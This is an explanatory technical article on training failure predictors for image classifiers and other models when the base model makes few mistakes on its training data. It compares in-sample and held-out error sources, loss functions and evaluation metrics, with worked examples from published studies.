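# Training a failure predictor when the model makes few errors on its training data

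## What is a failure predictor, and why are its positive examples scarce?

A failure predictor is a model that estimates whether another model's output is wrong. That other model, called the base model, might be an image classifier, a speech recogniser, a translation system or a policy that steers a robot. It returns an answer for every input, whether or not the answer is correct. An operator with a usable estimate of which answers are doubtful can hand those cases to a person or to a back-up system with other sensors, or trigger an alarm (Corbière et al., 2019, *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*).

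A failure predictor *g* estimates whether a base model *f* is wrong on an input *x*. It takes x, or something computed from x inside f, and returns a score between 0 and 1, where a high score means that f is probably wrong. Engineers train g by ordinary supervised learning. The label e(x) is 1 if f(x) differs from the recorded right answer *y* and 0 if they match, and an input with e(x) = 1 is a positive example. Engineers need y only to train and test g, and they want g because y is unknown when f is in use.

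Suppose a post office uses a base model f to read handwritten digits. Its engineers run f on labelled digits and record whether it errs. A clear 3 that f reads as 3 gets e = 0, and a 4 with a closed top that f reads as 9 gets e = 1. They then train the failure predictor g by lowering its cross-entropy loss, which is −ln g(x) for a positive example. If g first gives the closed 4 a score of 0.2, the loss on it is 1.61. Once training raises the score to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22. After enough such examples, g also gives high scores to closed 4s that weren't in its training data. The post office can then send a letter to a clerk when a new closed 4 scores 0.7, and let the machine sort a letter whose clear 3 scores 0.02.

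Where to draw the line between the two depends on costs. In Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, the risk to minimise charges 1 for every mistake the system lets through and c, a number between 0 and 1, for every input it hands over. The best rule is then to hand over whenever the probability of a mistake exceeds c. If a clerk's glance costs a tenth of a misrouted letter, the threshold is 0.1. (This takes g's score to be an honest probability, and the clerk to be right.)

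The predictor g can take different inputs and learn different targets. ConfidNet, built by Corbière and colleagues, is a stack of five fully connected layers that takes the features f computes just before its final classification. For language models, *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025) uses logistic regression or a small neural network on features that measure how probable the input text is. ConfidNet learns to predict the probability that f gave to the correct class, which is a graded stand-in for e(x). If that probability is above 1/2, f must have been right, and if it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, f must have been wrong.

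A classifier usually ends in a softmax, which turns its raw class scores into probabilities, and the largest of these can serve as a confidence score without a second model. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) showed that wrong predictions tend to have a lower top probability than right ones. However, the top probability of wrong predictions still averaged 78% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) points out that deployed vision systems often accept confident predictions automatically, so confident mistakes go unnoticed. A separate failure predictor g is useful mostly if it catches those mistakes.

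### Why large networks make few mistakes on their training data

A failure predictor needs many examples of f's mistakes to learn from. The data used to train f is large and already labelled, but it provides few such examples because modern networks get nearly all of their training data right.

The network makes few errors on its training data because it is overparameterized, meaning that it has more adjustable weights than training examples. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) describes a small version of the Inception image network with 1,649,402 weights, about 33 for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Training changes the weights in small steps, each of which lowers the loss on some training images. An image that the network still gets wrong has a large loss, which keeps moving the weights toward values that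 classify it correctly. With so many weights, there is nearly always a setting that classifies that image correctly without causing errors on the others. The small Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 89.05% on the test images.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced every training label with a random one. The labels no longer had any relation to the images, but the same network still reached 100% accuracy on the training set. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing gives. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without retuning. They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d input values each. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, such a network needs 103,072 weights, which is small by recent standards.

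The networks also fitted all the training labels when only some were corrupted. If a training image has the wrong label, f learns to repeat that label, so e(x) is 0 and g gets no positive example from it, though a similar label error in fresh data will count as a mistake.

More data does not close the gap between a model's training error and its error on new data, at least when the labels are noisy. Suppose that even the best possible classifier would disagree with the recorded labels at a rate q. Every classifier then has an error rate of at least q on new data. A classifier that fits its training set perfectly has a training error of zero, so its gap is at least q however large the training set grows. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) make this argument in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. They also hold that nobody has yet properly explained the well-established finding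 that networks can fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well. Test error often falls again once a network grows well past the size at which it can fit all its training data (the "double descent" curve), so engineers have little reason to choose a smaller network that would make some training errors.

Corbière and colleagues trained a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100. It classified 95.56% of its training images correctly, but only 65.96% of validation images. Its error rate was therefore about 4.4% on training images and 34% on validation images, nearly eight times as high. This is a mild case, because a training error above 4% still provides some positive examples. The Inception network on CIFAR-10 provided none, because it made no errors on its training data. If e(x) = 0 for every example, a g that returns 0 for every input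 has a perfect loss, which is the simplest way for a predictor fitted on f's own training data to fail.

### Scoring a failure predictor

Accuracy is the wrong measure for a failure predictor. If f makes 1,000 predictions and 10 are wrong, a g that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate but detects none of the mistakes. Most operators would much rather have a g that flags 8 of the 10 mistakes along with 50 of the 990 correct predictions, even though its accuracy is only 94.8%.

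Two other measures look at the whole ranking that g produces and need no threshold. Ten predictions are enough to show both, here in order of g's score:

| Score | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | right |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen mistake scores higher than a randomly chosen correct prediction. Two mistakes and eight correct predictions make 16 pairs. The mistake at 0.90 scores higher than all eight correct predictions and the one at 0.50 scores higher than six, so AUROC is 14/16, or 87.5%. Random scores give 50% on average.

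AUPR-Error is the area under the precision-recall curve with mistakes as the positive class. Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are mistakes, and recall is the share of all mistakes that g has flagged. The usual estimate of the area is the average of the precision values at each mistake, going down the list. Here the mistakes are in first and fourth place, where precision is 1 out of 1 and 2 out of 4, so the estimate is 75%. Chance level is the share of mistakes, here 20%.

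The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve and AUPR-Error can give quite different impressions of the same failure predictor. The g that caught 8 of 10 mistakes raised false alarms on only 5% of the correct predictions, which looks fine on a ROC curve. But its precision was 8 out of 58, or 14%, so a clerk would have to check 58 letters to find 8 mistakes. AUPR-Error reflects this low precision, and Corbière and colleagues use it as their main measure.

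It has a drawback of its own, which is easy to see in the softmax results of Hendrycks and Gimpel:

| Dataset | Test error of f | AUROC | AUPR-Error | Chance level of AUPR-Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.48% | 98% | 44% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.77% | 93% | 46% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.1% | 86% | 64% | 25% |

From top to bottom, the ranking gets worse by AUROC but better by AUPR-Error. AUPR-Error rises because mistakes become more common, so a flagged prediction is more likely to be wrong by chance. AUPR-Error is therefore a poor way to compare failure predictors whose base models have different error rates. This is a problem because some ways of collecting mistakes, such as holding data back from f, also change the base model. Some papers also treat correct predictions as the positive class, which makes the area high even when g is poor. On CIFAR-10, random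 scores would give 94%.

### Five causes of mistakes

So far we have treated all mistakes alike, but they have different causes, and what g learns depends on which ones it is trained on. The most careful inventory of mistakes comes from image classification. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), a panel of five reviewers examined all 676 apparent mistakes that a network with 3 billion parameters made on a 20,000-image part of the ImageNet validation set. The causes below follow that paper's categories fairly closely, with some regrouping.

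Many of a classifier's apparent mistakes come from label errors and ambiguous inputs. Of the 676, the panel found 298 where the prediction was correct, the case was unclear, or the recorded label was wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, have since relabelled all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. They found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect, 33.3% of images had several valid labels, and 3.8% showed no object from any ImageNet class. One picture labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. Mislabelled images are especially common among a classifier's mistakes, because a correct prediction on a mislabelled image counts as wrong. Using the new annotations, Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found wrong labels on 11.1% of all the images, 28% of those that one ResNet-50, a standard network, gets wrong, and 61%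 of those that all 66 classifiers trained with ImageNet labels get wrong. Selecting the most persistent mistakes therefore yields a larger share of annotation errors. The problem is smaller in some datasets, such as CIFAR-10, where Guo found only 0.8% of test labels to be wrong.

Confusable classes are the largest cause of the 378 mistakes that remained after the panel's review, accounting for 64.0%. A model may label a French horn as a cornet, for example, or mistake one dog breed for another. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) automated the sorting of mistakes in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* and applied it to 962 models. Confusions of this sort made up as much as 88% of the mistakes on animals and other organisms, and up to 50% on man-made objects. These inputs lie between two classes, so even an ideal classifier would give its top answer a modest probability,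 and low confidence from f should flag a fair number of them. Handing them to a person may not help, though, because someone without training may not be able to tell the two breeds apart either.

Rare subgroups are kinds of input that belong to a known class but have few training examples. The closest category in the inventory is "non-prototypical" images, such as a stove so unusual that the network called it a hamper, which make up 7.9% of the 378. The match is loose because an odd stove is a single picture, whereas a subgroup such as photographs taken at night can include images from every class.

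Misleading cues are features that accompany the right answer in the training data but aren't what the label refers to. For example, given a picture of a desk, a mouse and a monitor, the network returns "desktop computer" even though the picture contains no computer. The panel attributed 13.8% of the mistakes to misleading cues. These mistakes are presumably harder for a confidence score to catch than mistakes between confusable classes, because a strong cue can make f return a wrong answer with high confidence.

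The remaining cause is inputs unlike the training data, such as images from a new camera, images taken in fog, or objects for which f has no class. A classifier trained on ImageNet labels a chinchilla as a hamster because ImageNet has no chinchillas. The panel attributed 14.3% to cases like this, though it counted them as a type of confusable-class error. In an extreme case, Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a CIFAR-10 classifier and got an average top probability of 98%. Zhu and colleagues exclude objects from unknown classes from their definition of failure prediction, and their experiments suggest a reason to do so. Methods designed to detect such objects made it harder to detect ordinary mistakes on known classes. One of these methods lowered AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 84.91% to 79.56%.

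The percentages describe one strong network on one benchmark. A second network gave a similar split, but the test photographs for both were gathered in much the same way as the training ones. Inputs unlike the training data will be more common in use than in this benchmark. The causes also overlap. Peychev and colleagues put a mistake with several possible causes in the least severe category that fits, so checking the categories in a different order would give different percentages.

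Poor performance on a rare kind of mistake is easy to miss in the overall AUROC, which is an average over mistakes. If g reaches 93% on most mistakes but does no better than chance on a kind that makes up 8% of them, the total is still about 90%. Examples of the rarer kinds can be scarce even when mistakes in general are not. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a study of robot policies, the smallest classes of failure on one set of tasks had only 6 to 16 examples after merging, too few to measure accuracy reliably for each class.

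Because a large network makes so few mistakes on its own training data, the positive examples have to come from data held back from training, copies of the model, weaker models, altered inputs, or invented mistakes. Each of these error sources yields its own mixture of the five causes, and g can only learn how often f goes wrong on the kinds of input the source supplies. If a source contains no fog, for example, g won't learn from it to give a foggy road a high score. So for every error source, we need to ask which of the five kinds of mistake it contains, and how their proportions compare with those among the mistakes f will make in use.

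## Can it be trained on the model's own training data?

The training set is the easiest source of errors to use, because its examples already have labels and collecting the mistakes takes a single pass of f. Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet mainly in this way. However, f may make too few mistakes on the training set to learn from, and those it does make may be unlike the mistakes it will make in use. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the other.

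The severity of the shortage depends on the size of the dataset. The VGG-16 that misclassified 4.4% of its CIFAR-100 training images provides about 2,000 errors, and the same error rate on a training set as large as ImageNet's would provide about 50,000. A larger dataset doesn't remove the second fault.

### Why the remaining mistakes mislead

Suppose the post office's training set contains 300 closed 4s. Early in training f reads many of them as 9s, but by the end it gets 295 right. Engineers labelling this set for g then record e = 0 for those 295 and e = 1 for the other five. If f misreads one in three closed 4s on new letters, the 295 examples have taught g to expect far too few errors, which is arguably worse than having seen no closed 4s at all. The other five don't help much either, because they are the images f could not fit, perhaps because somebody mislabelled them or because a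 nearly identical image has a different label.

The random-label experiment by Zhang and colleagues is the extreme case. A failure predictor g trained on the mistakes the network f made on its training data would have learned to predict that f never fails, although f was wrong on about 90% of test images.

Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) make the argument in general form in *DEUP*. Their method, Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction, trains an error predictor to estimate f's expected loss at each input, then subtracts the loss caused by label noise, which no model could avoid. The remainder is epistemic uncertainty, which more data or a better model could remove. They train the error predictor on f's out-of-sample errors, meaning its errors on data outside its training set. They argue that using in-sample errors would severely limit how well the estimates carry over to new inputs and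 would generally make them too low.

The reason is that f's loss on an example usually falls a great deal once f trains on it. The error predictor minimises squared error, so its best estimate is the average loss over similar inputs, which is close to zero if f has fitted all of them. Lahlou and colleagues give their error predictor an optional input, a flag s that is 1 if x belongs to f's training set and 0 otherwise. A predictor trained only on in-sample errors would be trained entirely on examples with s = 1, then used on inputs with s = 0. They do allow in-sample errors in addition to out-of-sample ones, because the predictor can learn from them that uncertainty is low at the training points.

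Lahlou and colleagues also say that the loss-prediction module Yoo and Kweon proposed in 2019, which learns to predict f's loss, captures only the in-sample error. This is a particular drawback in active learning, where the system uses uncertainty estimates to choose which new examples to have labelled, so those estimates need to reflect where f would do badly on unseen data.

If g's average score equaled the VGG-16's failure rate on the CIFAR-100 training images and stayed the same on new images, g would underestimate the failure rate there by a factor of nearly eight.

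If every score is too low by the same factor, the fix is fairly easy: an operator can check a small labelled sample and lower the threshold. The ranking and AUROC stay the same. The closed 4s are harder to fix because their scores fall much further than those of digits that f reads equally well in training and in use. This changes the ranking, which adjusting the threshold can't correct.

Lahlou and colleagues' argument mostly concerns the level of the scores, and their main experiments don't compare a predictor trained on in-sample errors with the same predictor trained on out-of-sample ones. Corbière and colleagues' results are mildly encouraging about the ranking. ConfidNet, trained on f's own training images, raised AUROC over f's top probability from 91.53% to 92.12% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.67% to 86.28% on CIFAR-100. The gain was larger for a small network on MNIST, where AUPR-Error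 rose from 37.70% to 57.37%. So f's training data contains some usable information about f's mistakes, at least with the graded target that ConfidNet learns.

Another difficulty arises when g reads features computed inside f, as ConfidNet does. Training adjusts the features of each training image so that f's last layer gives the correct class a high probability, but new images have had no such adjustment. The last layer is the same function in both cases, so if its output probabilities are typically higher on training images than on new ones, the features going into it must differ too. A g trained on the training images' features may then draw its boundary where the features of few new images fall. This seems likely, but none of the studies discussed here measured the difference in features directly, so its size is unknown.

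### The ImageNet experiment

*Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss* (Luo, Wong and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest test of in-sample training. They trained failure predictors on ImageNet's 1.2 million training images and tested them on its 50,000 validation images. The base model and the failure predictor were each either a ViT, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, or a ResNet-50. They started each predictor from the weights of a trained classifier, replaced the last layer with one that gives a single score, and fine-tuned the predictor for one pass over the training images.

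The paper calls a correct prediction "positive", the opposite of the convention here. Its true positive rate is therefore the share of correct predictions that g accepts, and its true negative rate is the share of mistakes that g flags.

A ViT trained with an ordinary cross-entropy loss to predict another ViT's mistakes reached an AUROC of 51.6%, barely better than chance. It flagged 0.02% of the mistakes, or about 2 out of 8,050. Luo and colleagues attribute this to correct predictions dominating the training data, and designed a new loss to counter the imbalance.

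Their steep slope loss works as follows. The last layer of g computes z, the signed distance of the image's features from a flat boundary. A positive z means that g trusts the prediction and a negative z means that g flags it. The loss first squashes z into s = z/(1 + |z|), which lies between −1 and 1. If f was right, the loss is exp(−a·s) − exp(−a), which falls as s rises. If f was wrong, it is exp(b·s) − exp(−b), which rises with s. The subtracted constants make the lowest possible loss zero. (The formula printed in the paper has the signs in front of s the other way round, which contradicts its own description of the loss.)

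The constants a and b set how steep the two slopes are. For the ViT, Luo and colleagues used a = 1 and b = 3. With these values, the loss for a mistake that g rates as trustworthy is 4.43 at z = 1 and 9.44 at z = 3, compared with 1.31 and 3.05 under cross-entropy. The largest possible loss for such a mistake is about 20, which is 8.5 times the maximum of 2.35 for a correct prediction that g flags.

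With this loss, the AUROC of the ViT on the ViT rose to 73.7%, and g flagged 38.3% of the mistakes. It also flagged 12.5% of the correct predictions. On the 50,000 validation images, that makes about 3,100 mistakes caught and 5,200 false alarms, a precision of 37%. The AUROC for all four pairings was:

| Failure predictor g | Base model f | Error rate of f | Cross-entropy | True-class probability | Steep slope |
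|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | ViT | 16.1% | 51.6% | 60.1% | 73.7% |
| ViT | ResNet-50 | 31.3% | 51.2% | 66.2% | 74.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT | 16.1% | 53.4% | 55.6% | 64.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 31.3% | 52.4% | 62.7% | 67.9% |

The paper's AUPR-Error figures for ImageNet are questionable. When a ViT predicts the failures of a ViT classifier, AUPR-Error falls from 15.80% with cross-entropy to 10.26% with the steep slope loss, while AUROC rises by 22 points. Chance level for AUPR-Error is 16.1%, so the predictor with the higher AUROC appears to be well below chance. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the level of the scores, but AUPR-Error depends only on their order.

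The reported AUROC and AUPR-Error cannot both describe the same ranking. Precision at a given mistake is k/(k + j), where k is the number of mistakes ranked at or above it and j is the number of correct predictions ranked above it. The AUROC fixes the average of j, and the lowest average precision possible with that average gives an AUPR-Error of about 24%. Reversing the ranking, so that the most trusted predictions come first, gives about 10%, so the AUPR-Error was probably calculated from scores with the wrong sign. The paper's figures for MNIST and CIFAR-10 don't have this problem.

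In-sample errors can be useful for training, since the steep slope loss got 73.7% from the same images and mistakes that gave cross-entropy 51.6%. Something about the training must also have held cross-entropy back. Luo and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, though a single pass at a low learning rate could just as well have left g undertrained. They tuned the training settings for cross-entropy and focal loss, which counts against undertraining. On the other hand, the steep slope loss produced gradients about twice as large as cross-entropy did, so g could learn faster in its one pass. Gradient size can't be the whole explanation, because the true-class target had smaller gradients than cross-entropy and still gave a better ranking.

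The ImageNet results also lack a comparison with f's own top probability. On CIFAR-100 that score reaches an AUROC of about 86%, so 73.7% may well be worse than what it would achieve on ImageNet without extra training.

Luo and colleagues also prove that g's average loss on its training examples approaches its average loss on new data as the number of training examples grows. The proof assumes that the training pairs of image and correctness label come from the same distribution as new pairs. In-sample labels break that assumption because f was fitted to those images, so the proof doesn't apply to the experiment.

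The table also suggests that g need not share f's architecture. The ViT predicted the ResNet's mistakes better than another ResNet did, with an AUROC of 74.3% against 67.9%. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result for language models. Across five model families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, models were not consistently better at predicting whether their own answers were correct than whether other models' answers were. An engineer could therefore build g from a different model to avoid f's fitted features. However, the ViT in this experiment had also trained on ImageNet, and the correctness labels would still come from f's in-sample errors.

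### Remedies that keep the training data

The obvious response to a shortage of mistakes is to count each one more heavily. Luo and colleagues tried this with cross-entropy for the ViT on the ViT:

| Weight on each mistake | Mistakes flagged | Correct predictions flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.01% | 51.6% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 2.1% | 52.1% |
| 10 | 55.5% | 54.0% | 51.5% |
| 15 | 94.5% | 94.9% | 50.8% |
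| 20 | 99.5% | 99.7% | 51.5% |

As the weight rises, g flags more mistakes, but it flags correct predictions at almost the same rate, because reweighting mostly moves the threshold. If the true probability of failure at some input is p, and each mistake counts w times, the score that minimises the loss is wp/(wp + 1 − p). This raises all the scores but keeps them in the same order. With w = 10, for example, an input with p = 0.05 gets a score of 0.34 and one with p = 0.2 gets 0.71.

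We can also use the table to estimate roughly how many mistakes f made on the ImageNet training set. A g that can't tell mistakes from correct predictions gives every input nearly the same score, and that score passes 0.5 when the weight equals the ratio of correct predictions to mistakes. This happens at a weight of about 10, so roughly one in eleven training predictions was wrong, or about 100,000 in total. Cross-entropy's poor results were therefore probably not due to a small absolute number of mistakes to learn from.

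A "class-balanced" version of cross-entropy doesn't fit the pattern, because it reached an AUROC of 65.6%. It uses one fixed weight for mistakes and another for correct predictions, both set by a formula from the number of each. The table also covers fixed weights with ratios from 1 to 20, but none of these did better than 52.1%. The overall size of the weights may have mattered, since it affects how fast g learns. Whatever the reason, the near-chance result for cross-entropy seems sensitive to details of training.

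Reweighting can do harm when mistakes are few. *Improving the Reliability for Confidence Estimation* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2022) added it to ConfidNet on MNIST, and AUPR-Error fell from 45.89% to 31.67%. Showing g the mistakes more often, instead of reweighting them, lowered it to 33.57%. Both results are worse than the 35.05% achieved by using f's own top probability. A likely reason is that g memorises the few mistakes when each one counts for so much. On CIFAR-10, neither method changed the result by more than 0.2 points.

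Focal loss is a subtler form of reweighting that gives less weight to examples g already gets right. If g gives the correct label a probability of p, focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)². An example with p = 0.9 then contributes a hundredth of its usual loss, so the many easy correct predictions have little influence. Focal loss did not help much. Luo and colleagues got an AUROC of 52.4% with it when a ViT predicted the errors of a ViT, and Qu and colleagues found that it slightly lowered ConfidNet's AUPR-Error on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

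#### Graded targets

Another remedy is to get more information from the correct predictions. The right/wrong target e(x) is 0 for both a clear 3 and a closed 4 that f only just reads correctly. ConfidNet's target is the probability that f gave to the true class, which might be 0.99 for the 3 and 0.60 for the 4. g can learn from this difference that closed 4s are risky, even if f got every one of them right.

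On CIFAR-10, Corbière and colleagues found an AUPR-Error of 49.94% with this graded target and 47.95% with a right/wrong target. On CamVid, a set of road scenes in which f assigns a class to every pixel, the figures were 50.51% and 48.96%. These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of the target, because the graded version used a squared-error loss and the right/wrong version used cross-entropy.

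A variant of the target divides the true-class probability by the top probability, so every correct prediction gets exactly 1 and only mistakes get graded values. With this ratio, AUPR-Error fell to 48.78% on CIFAR-10 but rose to 51.35% on CamVid. Mistakes are scarce on CIFAR-10 but plentiful on CamVid, where every pixel is an example. Grading correct predictions therefore seems to help most when there are few mistakes to learn from, as Corbière and colleagues suggest, though the differences are only one or two points.

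Graded targets also helped on ImageNet, where the true-class probability beat cross-entropy in all four pairings. The paper reports that g flagged no mistakes with this target in any of them, but the threshold for flagging was very low, one in a thousand, so AUROC is the fairer measure. Graded targets only help, however, if f is less sure of the harder training examples. If training continues until f gives every closed 4 a probability of 0.999, the differences between the targets disappear along with the mistakes. Targets recorded earlier in f's training avoid this, but using them counts as borrowing errors from another version of the model.

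*Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2020) uses another kind of graded target. Its method, RED, assigns each prediction 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then subtracts f's top probability to get a residual. A correct prediction with a top probability of 0.62 has a residual of +0.38, and a mistake with 0.90 has −0.90. A Gaussian process, a model that also estimates its own uncertainty, learns to predict the residual from the input and f's output probabilities. RED then adds the predicted residual to the top probability to get its score. If the input and the output probabilities are both far from those of all the examples the Gaussian process learned from, the predicted residual shrinks towards zero and the score returns to f's top probability, which is a sensible default.

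RED makes explicit that a second model is worth having only if it can correct f's own estimate. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan (2025) show that this depends on whether f is multicalibrated. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the inputs to which it gives a probability of 80%. It is multicalibrated if this also holds within every subgroup that some chosen class of functions can pick out, such as the closed 4s. They prove that a loss predictor that improves on f's own estimate reveals a failure of multicalibration, and that any such failure allows an improved loss predictor. In their experiments, loss predictors also tended to work better on models with a larger multicalibration error. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) states the theoretical result for right/wrong errors, with improvement measured by squared error.

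Training on in-sample errors can also teach g to correct f's scores in the wrong direction. Suppose f gets every training image right with an average top probability of 0.97. The average residual is then +0.03, so f is slightly underconfident on the training set and g learns to raise its scores. But if f is right on only 85% of the new images to which it gives 0.97, g should lower those scores by 0.12. Qiu and Miikkulainen partly guard against this by adding f's validation data to RED's training examples.

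#### Training for changed proportions

Qu and colleagues keep the training data but change how g learns from it. They want g to handle proportions of mistakes and kinds of input that differ from those it trains on. They use meta-learning, which exposes a model to changed conditions during training so that it learns to adapt to them.

Each training step uses two batches from the training set, the first for practice training and the second as a practice test. The method takes a trial gradient step on the first batch and measures the loss of the resulting g on the second. It then returns to the original weights and updates them to lower the sum of the first batch's loss before the trial step and the second batch's loss after it. In symbols, with weights φ and a trial step of size α, it minimises L₁(φ) + L₂(φ − α∇L₁(φ)). For a small α, the second term is roughly L₂(φ) − α∇L₁(φ)·∇L₂(φ), so the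 method favours weights at which a step that lowers the loss on one batch also lowers it on the other.

The method deliberately makes the two batches differ. On odd-numbered steps, it picks a random share of correct predictions, between 0 and 100%, for the practice test. On even-numbered steps, it draws the batches from different groups of images, which it finds by clustering the images on the mean and spread of their features.

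On the small datasets the gains were slight. AUPR-Error rose from 45.89% to 47.05% on MNIST and from 49.94% to 50.30% on CIFAR-10. The MNIST test set contains only about 90 mistakes, so a difference of one point there may be noise. On ImageNet, adding the method to the steep slope loss raised AUROC from 73.68% to 78.60%, which is more substantial. (The AUPR-Error figures have the same fault as those of Luo and colleagues.)

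Qu and colleagues also tested it on depth estimation, where f estimates how far each point in a picture is from the camera. An estimate counts as wrong if it is off by 25% or more. Only 0.2% of estimates were wrong on the training part of KITTI, a driving dataset. On new KITTI images, the method barely raised AUROC, from 89.5% to 89.8%. On Cityscapes, another driving dataset, it raised AUROC from 40.0%, which is worse than chance, to 60.1%, which is still fairly weak.

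Mixing the batches differently doesn't fully explain the gains. With a predictor fine-tuned on Cityscapes, training g on both batches together raised AUROC from 84.9% to 86.7%, while using the trial step raised it to 93.3%.

### Mistakes that the training set does not contain

The loss function is a sum over training examples. Changing it can alter how much each example counts and how steeply the loss rises, but it can't add a term for a mistake the model didn't make on those examples. If the model makes no errors (e = 0) on any training example of some kind, the failure predictor g is trained to predict that this kind of input is safe, however the examples are weighted.

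Of the five causes of mistakes, label errors are probably overrepresented among in-sample mistakes, because they are hard to fit until training is nearly complete. A g trained on these mistakes learns partly to recognise images that annotators mislabelled. Mistakes between confusable classes mostly disappear from the training set as f memorises the images, though a graded target can preserve some trace of them. Rare subgroups have so few examples that a large network can easily memorise them all. Misleading cues are an even greater problem, because the cue accompanies the right answer in most training images, so g's training examples mainly pair it with correct predictions. Inputs unlike the training data are missing by definition.

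Whether g can still recognise failures of the last kind is a question for experiment. Luo and colleagues took the ViT that they had trained with the steep slope loss on ordinary images and tested it on altered versions of the validation set. From the rates they report, one can work out how many predictions g flagged in total:

| Validation images | Predictions that are wrong | Predictions that g flags | AUROC |
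|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16% | 17% | 73.7% |
| Motion blur | 57% | 52% | 69.5% |
| Zoom blur | 60% | 46% | 70.9% |
| Defocus blur | 68% | 32% | 64.3% |
| Glass blur | 71% | 58% | 70.2% |
| Repainted in another style | 84% | 77% | 67.7% |
| Adversarial | 94% | 24% | 65.4% |

The results are better than expected from the argument about missing examples. Although g was not trained on such images, it flagged many more predictions on most of the altered sets, perhaps because blurred or repainted images have something in common with the ordinary images that are hard for f. But with defocus blur, the share of wrong predictions quadrupled while the share that g flagged only doubled. On the adversarial images, which an attack had changed to make f misclassify them, g accepted about three-quarters of the predictions even though 94% of them were wrong.

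## Does holding data out supply enough errors?

Engineers can avoid the distortion of in-sample errors by holding some labelled examples out of f's training set. They train f on the rest, run it on the held-out examples, and record which ones it gets wrong. These are the same sort of errors that f will make in use, at least on similar inputs. Whether this yields enough errors depends on how accurate f is and how much data the engineers can spare.

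Lahlou and colleagues present this procedure as the first algorithm in DEUP. It requires a trained model f, a held-out set of labelled examples, and an estimate a(x) of the loss that label noise causes at each input x.

1. Run f on every held-out input and compute its loss against the recorded answer.
2. Pair each input with its loss. These pairs are the training set for the error predictor.
3. Fit the error predictor e(x) to the pairs by least squares.
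4. Return e(x) − a(x) as the epistemic uncertainty at x.

Someone who only wants a failure predictor can stop after step 3, because a clerk needs to see a misread letter whatever the cause. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the best least-squares fit at x is the probability that f is wrong at x.

The recorded errors are unbiased because f's weights don't depend on the held-out answers. For a given input, the recorded answer is a fresh draw from the possible answers for such inputs, so the average loss over many such draws equals f's expected loss. Suppose the post office holds back a tenth of its 300 closed 4s. f trains on the other 270 and misreads about 10 of the 30 held back, the same one-in-three rate as on new letters. When f trained on all 300, it misread only five of them, a far lower rate. With 30 examples the estimate is still rough, with a standard error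 of about 9 percentage points.

This only works if the engineers deploy the same f that they ran on the held-out data. If they later retrain f on everything to get the lost examples back, g will have learned to predict the failures of a model that is no longer in use. They also shouldn't use the same split to decide when to stop training f or which of several versions to keep, because that favours a version that happens to do well on the split, and it will make slightly fewer errors there than on new data. And the new inputs have to resemble the held-out ones.

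### Held-out errors against in-sample errors

Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on f's training set and, for comparison, on a validation set containing 10% of the samples. The table gives AUPR-Error for both, with f's own top probability in the last column:

| Dataset and base model | Trained on f's training set | Trained on the validation set | Top probability of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, network with one hidden layer | 57.34% | 33.41% | 37.70% |
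| MNIST, small convolutional network | 43.94% | 34.22% | 35.05% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 50.72% | 47.96% | 48.18% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 49.94% | 48.93% | 45.36% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 73.68% | 73.85% | 71.99% |
| CamVid, SegNet | 50.28% | 50.15% | 48.53% |

ConfidNet did worse when trained on held-out data in five of the six rows. In the first three, that version also did worse than f's top probability, so training a second model gave no benefit.

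Corbière and colleagues blame the small number of errors. Both MNIST networks classify more than 97% of training and validation images correctly, so a small validation set doesn't contain more errors than the training set. The convolutional network misclassifies about 90 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, and at that rate it would make only about 54 errors on 6,000 held-out images.

A held-out split that takes a share v of the data contains more errors than the remaining training data when f's error rate on new data is more than (1 − v)/v times its training error rate. For a 10% split, that threshold is 9. The VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 comes fairly close, with an error rate on new data nearly eight times its training error rate. If the 10% came out of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images, ConfidNet had about 2,000 errors among 45,000 training images to learn from, or 1,700 among 5,000 held-out images.

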